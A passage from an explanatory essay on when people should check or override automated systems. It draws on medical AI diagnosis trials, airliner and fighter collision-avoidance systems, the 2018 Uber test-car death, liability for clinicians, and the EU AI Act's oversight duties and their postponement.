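| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone in only three of the seven studies, and in those three the clinicians alone were already more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But the pattern could also arise without discouragement. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the nurse is wrong in most disagreements because the machine makes fewer mistakes than she does. Five of the studies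 also used a simulated AI, and both studies with a real one showed a gain.

### Good advice that doctors reject

People checking a machine can be less accurate than the machine alone if they accept its wrong answers or reject its right ones. Several recent studies found that rejecting right answers reduced accuracy more. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, worked through difficult written cases. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 37.2 percent of cases without AI and 57.5 percent with suggestions from GPT-5, compared with 77.1 percent for GPT-5 alone. When doctors were initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, they adopted its answer in 85 of 178 cases. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect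 suggestion.

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues fits the same pattern. Their counts imply that the model alone was right in 87.5 percent of the 736 decisions, compared with 82.6 percent for the physicians who used it. The physicians kept their right answers in 31 cases where the model was wrong, but stayed wrong in 61 cases where it was right. In the diagnostic trial described earlier, Everett and colleagues report that the AI alone scored 90 percent in the abstract and 87 percent in the results section. Both scores are higher than those of the physicians who used it.

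Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, tested a system close to the one in the worked example. It classified ear images with 95 percent accuracy. Three professors of ear medicine were right 78.7 percent of the time alone and 89.7 percent with its help. When the 13 doctors in the study first disagreed with the system and then rejected its answer, they corrected an error in 33 of 104 cases. In the other 71, they either overturned a correct answer or replaced one wrong answer with another. Professors were right in 11 of 26 rejections and junior residents in 8 of 48, so experience helped, but not enough to make overriding the system clearly worthwhile.

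The ear study may underrate the doctors. It included only images on which two specialists agreed, which removed some of the difficult cases where a doctor's objection might have been most valuable. Every doctor also did the AI-supported reading three months after the unaided one, so learning could account for part of the improvement.

The general pattern has exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, even though the model was more accurate than the average person. The analysis suggests that people contributed to the answers rather than merely adopting the model's. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, neither the clinician nor the AI had the final say. A formula gave equal weight to the AI's probability and a senior clinician's stated confidence. The combined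 result was correct in 98.1 percent of cases from an outside dataset, compared with 96.8 percent for the clinicians and about 97 percent for the AI across datasets. The gain over the AI is small and the comparison is rough, but the method lets a confident clinician sway the result when the AI's prediction is uncertain.

These experiments used models that are already behind the best available. Newer models probably make fewer errors on the same kinds of tasks, so routinely overriding them would do even worse. They may also make a different kind of error, and no experiment described here measures how well specialists catch it.

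### Airliners: a rule that favours the machine

Aviation authorities have given a machine priority over human judgement in one kind of emergency. An airliner's collision-avoidance system exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two equipped aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. Each instruction, called a resolution advisory, comes about 25 seconds before a possible collision, according to MiGFlug's *The Machine That Overrules the Pilot*.

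On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. As Learmount reported for FlightGlobal, the Tupolev's crew received an instruction to climb from their collision-avoidance system and an instruction to descend from the air traffic controller. They descended, but the Boeing's crew was also descending, following the instruction from its own system, and the aircraft collided. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, records 71 deaths.

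The Tupolev's crew had conflicting instructions. The German investigators said the only procedure the system allowed was to follow the advisory, but FlightGlobal notes that the flight manual, Russian regulations and even the manufacturer's guidance conflicted with this. Airbus' *Safety Innovation #11* (2023) says that, to resolve this, the International Civil Aviation Organization and national authorities decided that the system's instructions would take precedence.

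The pilot still has some authority. The UK CAA's current rule, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells crews to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. The system therefore sets the direction, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre but can decline it if, for example, the aircraft cannot climb safely.

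The task suits this arrangement because there are few options and little time, and the crew of a second aircraft is relying on the first to do its part. A pilot with a good reason to descend can't know that the other crew isn't descending too. An override meant to prevent a collision can therefore cause one, even if it would be sensible for one aircraft alone.

The machine's advice can also be wrong or out of date. In 2001 two wide-body aircraft carrying 677 people narrowly missed each other over Japan after a similar conflict between a controller and the system. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the software of the time could not reverse an advisory in such a situation. The version now mandatory in Europe can do so. The authorities dealt with the machine's errors by improving the software rather than giving crews more freedom to disagree with it.

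### Fighter aircraft: a machine that takes the controls

The US Air Force went further with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which pulls a fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that pilots sometimes can't save themselves because they black out under high g-forces, become disoriented or fixate on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes.

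Popular Science reports that two F-16 pilots lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the software took over. AFRL credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. These counts include only successes, so they don't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to act.

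The pilot flies normally until a crash is imminent and can override the recovery, as Defence Blog explains, but the recovery starts without the pilot's approval. Requiring approval would defeat the system's purpose, since an unconscious pilot can't give it. An unnecessary pull-up usually just spoils a manoeuvre, while a missed one is fatal, so it can be right for the machine to act even when a crash is not certain.

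The flight control software of the 737 MAX also acted without the pilots' approval, but its mistaken action could bring down the aircraft. Even when an emergency leaves no time for human approval, automatic control is therefore justified only if the machine's action is safe when its judgement is wrong, or if its judgement is extremely reliable.

### Why keep a person on each case?

Work on a hospital ward is broader than avoiding a collision and allows more time. There, the best reason to keep a human check is that conditions may differ from those in which the machine was shown to be accurate. GPT-5 was scored on written cases, which supply selected facts about a single diagnosis, so Bentegeac and colleagues decline to conclude from its score that it should replace doctors. They cite a review in which language models beat humans in only a third of direct comparisons. The models did so less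 often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced, though many of those models are now old.

People, like machines, struggle in unfamiliar conditions, and they must first notice that a case is unusual. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. The argument for relying on a person in unusual cases is strong when that person has their own evidence, as a nurse at the bedside does, and weak otherwise.

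Machine failures are also correlated. A faulty update can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses the software, whereas a tired doctor's mistakes are limited to one ward. A person checking each case might catch the mistake, but only if they don't share the error. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and machines may rely on the same literature and conventional assumptions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models mostly failed to meet the conditions on correlated errors under which adding a person reliably improves forecasts, and that changing the prompts did little to help. A repeated error is easier to find by auditing a sample, but patients may be harmed before the auditor finds it.

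Some people also try to exploit a fixed rule. A patient who learns which answers lead to a prescription can give those answers. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that a decision maker gets better information from someone who may be working against her if she commits to a rule some of the time and otherwise keeps her discretion. This supports human review of unpredictable cases but doesn't require a person to approve every case.

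Many decisions involve values and circumstances as well as facts. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites findings that language models recommended more tests and referrals than treating physicians did, at a higher projected cost, and that clinicians wrote more practical and cost-effective care plans than a conversational AI. A diagnostic accuracy score doesn't measure whether a patient can get to the clinic every week or would rather avoid surgery. Such considerations are a reason for the patient and clinician to choose the treatment, even if that means rejecting the machine's plan, but they don't entitle the clinician to overrule a more accurate diagnosis.

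Finally, people want somebody to answer for a decision that harms them. A required signature can identify someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't give that person control if they have no realistic chance of detecting the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter test, which requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. That person might be whoever decided where the system could operate, rather than the nurse who gave the final approval.

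### Checking each case or controlling the limits

An organisation can stop requiring a person to approve each output before it takes effect and still have people control the system's limits. Those people decide which cases the system handles, what it may do, when it must hand over, and when to switch it off. Aviation authorities did roughly this when they told pilots to follow collision advisories but kept control of the rules and the approved software.

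Limits can also capture some of what a good checker knows. If the disagreements show that nurses are usually right about dialysis patients, the hospital can send all such patients to a nurse and let the machine decide the others, so that it no longer relies on a busy nurse remembering to object. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar made a similar proposal for X-rays. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance did not improve performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave its output too little weight. He suggests that the AI read the cases in which its confidence is high and that clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

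As with audits, the drawback is delay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that oversight above the level of individual cases scales well but "sees individual harm late". The people who set the limits also need enough practice with real cases to recognise when those limits are wrong.

Before dropping a check, a hospital can use silent running to find out who was right when staff and the machine disagreed. It should sort these disagreements by type of patient and by the harm at stake, because an overall score would hide the 30 cases where the nurse in the example could help. It should also count the nurse's time. At five minutes per patient, checking all 1,000 takes about 83 hours and, at best in that example, produces correct results for 18 more patients.

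If the results favour the machine, the hospital can stop requiring approval but still let staff object. Airline pilots can decline an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and fighter pilots can override an automatic recovery. A nurse who sees a catheter when she is about to give a treatment should still be able to stop, even if nobody asks her to approve the other 999 cases.

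## Who has authority, and who is liable, when the final check fails?

A nurse has authority over a treatment if she can stop it and responsibility if she must answer for the outcome. There is liability if a court can make her or her employer pay for the harm. When a machine does most of the work, the person who makes the final check often has more responsibility than authority, because she answers for a result that depends mostly on choices by the developer, the buyer and the manager who set the staffing.

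### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident began with a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks. A valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer how much water the system held from a tank that stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix the pipe.

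Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish adds that regulators consider an autopilot to work correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure.

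Both crews made serious mistakes, and Elish does not deny it. Her argument is about who else had control, and it concerns public blame rather than legal liability. Operators are not always blamed, however. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months tracing it to the manufacturer before the story became public.

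### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, describes her job as watching the road and the system, keeping her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, taking over in an emergency, and reporting anything unusual on a tablet. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

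| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
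| About 1 | Vasquez looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded as the software prepared to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise it relied on the operator. Volvo's emergency braking system was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the companies considered the two incompatible. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, the braking system prevented the car from hitting Herzberg in 17 of them, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

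A television show was streaming on Vasquez's phone throughout the trip, and NTSB investigators concluded that the phone had distracted her. Her lawyers said she was looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). The investigators found that she had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds and that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. Managers seldom checked the videos from inside the cars, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

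Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should have put a second employee in the car. The prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

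The case only partly fits Elish's concept. Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since she could see the road and brake at any time. But Uber had given one person long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly, then removed a backup that might have covered for her. The accident report attributes the crash to several parties, while the criminal case ended with one conviction. The two are not strictly comparable, because accident investigators do not assign legal fault.

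### Why claims reach the clinician first

Lawton and colleagues describe a similar risk in medicine. A clinician can become a "liability sink", drawing liability away from everyone else involved in an AI system as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. A clinician who can only accept or override a recommendation may not know, for example, that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. She can't inspect how it reached its recommendation, yet she is responsible for acting on it. Making her own decision before she sees the recommendation helps only when the two agree. If they disagree, she must still choose between her own judgement and a process she can't examine.

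The law in England and Wales makes her the easiest person to sue.

| Whom the patient could sue | Basis of the claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | Her care was negligent | Fewest obstacles, and her employer usually pays |
| The hospital | Its own arrangements, such as staff training, were negligent | The patient has to prove more about what caused the harm |
| The developer | The product was defective | The patient has to find and prove the defect, which takes costly expertise |

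An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the patient can expect the hospital to be able to pay. But the claim still requires a finding that the clinician was at fault. A claim against the developer falls under a 1987 law that apparently does not treat software sold without hardware as a product. The law also judges defects as of the time of supply, so later updates don't count, and it gives developers a defence based on the state of the art at that time. A clinician who loses can ask the developer to contribute, but she must show that the developer was liable too, and the developer's contract may rule out such a request.

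Lawton and colleagues offer a legal analysis and do not count claims, so it is unclear how often this happens. Their lead author, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust, declares himself "a potential liability sink". Their reasoning is still convincing, because a patient's lawyer has good reason to choose the cheapest claim against someone whose employer can pay. Lawton and colleagues also warn that clinicians who face this risk may switch the software off.

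### Does a named person take more care?

A good argument for individual responsibility is that someone who knows she will have to answer for the result has a reason to check again, whereas if several people could prevent an error, each can leave it to the others. Naming one person also tells an injured patient whom to approach first. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way.

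Liability can sharpen care only if the person is able to take more of it, however. US courts often assess negligence with the Learned Hand formula, which Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to AI. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital's software makes 10,000 recommendations a year and gets 100 wrong. Nurses who have one minute per case miss 50 of the errors, and nurses who have three minutes miss 20. The extra time comes to 333 hours, or about $30,000 at $90 an hour. If a missed error does $5,000 of harm on average, catching 30 more prevents $150,000 of harm. The hospital should pay for the extra time, and threatening the nurses with lawsuits is no substitute, because they don't set the staffing.

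Uber's experience also suggests that threats have limited effect. Operators could lose their jobs for using a phone while driving, yet Uber caught 18 of them doing it between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked. Uber might have deterred more of them by checking often, which only it could do.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the provider's duty, the people who oversee a system must be able to

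- understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Oversight of the sepsis software in Henderson would have required the nurses to know which facts the score left out and Hart to have a way to halt the protocol. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest requirement, since physicians in the Pakistani trial still included a language model's errors in their answers despite training.

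The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Hart had the competence to see the danger, but the charge nurse had more authority, so a hospital that assigned oversight to nurses in his position would have to give them more authority.

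These articles specify what the person must be able to do, beyond simply being present. But neither sets a minimum catch rate or requires a test of whether overseers notice errors. The closest thing to a rule about the check itself applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt.

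### When the duties apply

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

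Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. If a system is on the market before the duties take effect for it, they apply only once its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of an unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own safety law gives equal protection. A hospital could therefore still be using software in 2029 that never had to meet the oversight requirements.

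The amendment also weakened a separate duty to train staff to use AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence.

### A health rule and an aviation rule

Under NHS England's 2022 guidance on AI, as Lawton and colleagues describe it, a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. The guidance does not require evidence that the professional can detect the software's errors, so a hospital could comply with it by assigning a clinician who has 20 seconds to review each case.

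The corresponding US aviation rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and [...] the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said that a pilot, including a remote pilot, can delegate authority to the automation and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility for the flight. Pritchett considers this a poor arrangement when the automation can't detect its own limits and signal for help, because the pilot then has to notice every problem in time.

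The aviation rule does not require evidence that pilots catch the automation's errors either. But it gives the pilot authority along with responsibility, and other rules require pilots to have flown recently, which is at least some evidence of skill. The NHS rule gives the clinician the final decision, but she has little authority in practice if she can only accept or reject what appears on the screen. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act will not apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules.

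### Do oversight duties excuse weak systems?

Some critics think a legal duty of oversight can make things worse. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one critic complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is looking over it. A developer can then sell a system that is too unreliable to work alone, a hospital can buy it, and both can point to the nurse as the safeguard. Developers also have a commercial incentive to present software as support for clinicians rather than as a diagnostic tool, because they can then get it to market faster and more cheaply.

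The AI Act lists the abilities that overseers need, so Htin is too harsh on the text in arguing that laws such as this one require oversight without ensuring the capacity for it. The Act also describes oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after a system has met the other requirements, so a provider can't legally use a human check to make up for poor accuracy. Htin's criticism is more convincing about how organisations may comply. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, although a chart doesn't show whether the people assigned to check have ever caught an error.

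### Shared liability, product liability and proof

Lawton and colleagues cite Smith and Fotheringham's proposal that clinicians and developers share the risk by paying into a common insurance scheme that covers harm from AI. Patients would not have to work out who was at fault. But a developer with a bad product might pay no more than one with a good product, so premiums would have to reflect each developer's record.

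Another remedy is to make developers easier to sue. According to Htin, the EU's Product Liability Directive lets courts presume that an AI system caused the harm when the system's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The developer then has to produce evidence to the contrary. Htin wants a similar rule in US negligence law, under which an unexplained injury would create a presumption against the developer unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would shift costs toward the developer, which can often prevent errors most cheaply because one software improvement protects patients in every hospital that uses it. But following a standard can become mere paperwork, and complete records don't show that nurses can catch a wrong dose.

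Htin would also hold deployers negligent if they put a person in charge of a system without designing the work around what people can do, or without training them for its failures. A court or regulator could go further and require the hospital to show what share of seeded errors its staff catch under normal staffing, with their usual screen and time per case. If they caught 40 percent, the hospital could no longer describe the nurse as an adequate safeguard, and would have to improve the check or restrict the software. The test should assess the arrangement as a whole, because using the scores to discipline individual nurses would create new liability sinks.

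### What to build into the check

**Time to decide.** A person can be responsible for an intervention only if there is time to make one. For a car that has to stop before it reaches an obstacle,

warning time needed = reaction time + speed / (2 × deceleration)

The Uber car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and the police estimated that it could slow by about 9 metres per second every second. Braking therefore adds 1.1 seconds to the warning a driver needs. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the warning has to come 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber's warning came with no more than 0.2 seconds left, while Volvo's disabled system would have given 2.5 seconds in the simulation. A hospital can similarly time a proper check and compare the result with the time the rota allows. If the rota doesn't allow enough, the hospital should not count the check as a safeguard.

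A stop button is of little use if nobody knows what to do after pressing it. Halting the fluids in Henderson would still have left a woman with dangerously low blood pressure, so the safe response was to pause the protocol and call a physician immediately. Staff also need a way to stop the software for all patients when the same error keeps appearing, and someone on each shift needs the authority to do so.

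**Protection for people who override.** Htin describes social workers who face blame if they override an algorithm and a tragedy follows, or if they follow it and it discriminates. In the triage example from the previous section, the nurse was right to challenge every "not urgent" rating she disagreed with, even though most of her challenges were mistaken. If her manager reprimanded her for each mistake, she would soon stop challenging ratings, and urgent patients wrongly rated "not urgent" would wait. The hospital should judge her overrides by what she knew at the time and review her approvals just as closely.

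Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These logs may show what the software produced but not what the nurse had in front of her. A useful log would also record the software version, the evidence on the screen, what she opened, how long she had, and any objection she raised. It should include the errors she caught, too. Pritchett points out that pilots deal with technical malfunctions on about 20 percent of normal flights, none of which appear in accident statistics.

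Such logs can be evidence against the checker as well as for her. The data and video from the Uber car showed that Vasquez was looking away, but also that the software held back the brakes for a second without warning her. A clinician who wants the developer to share the cost of a claim will need the same kind of record, and may need it long after six months have passed.
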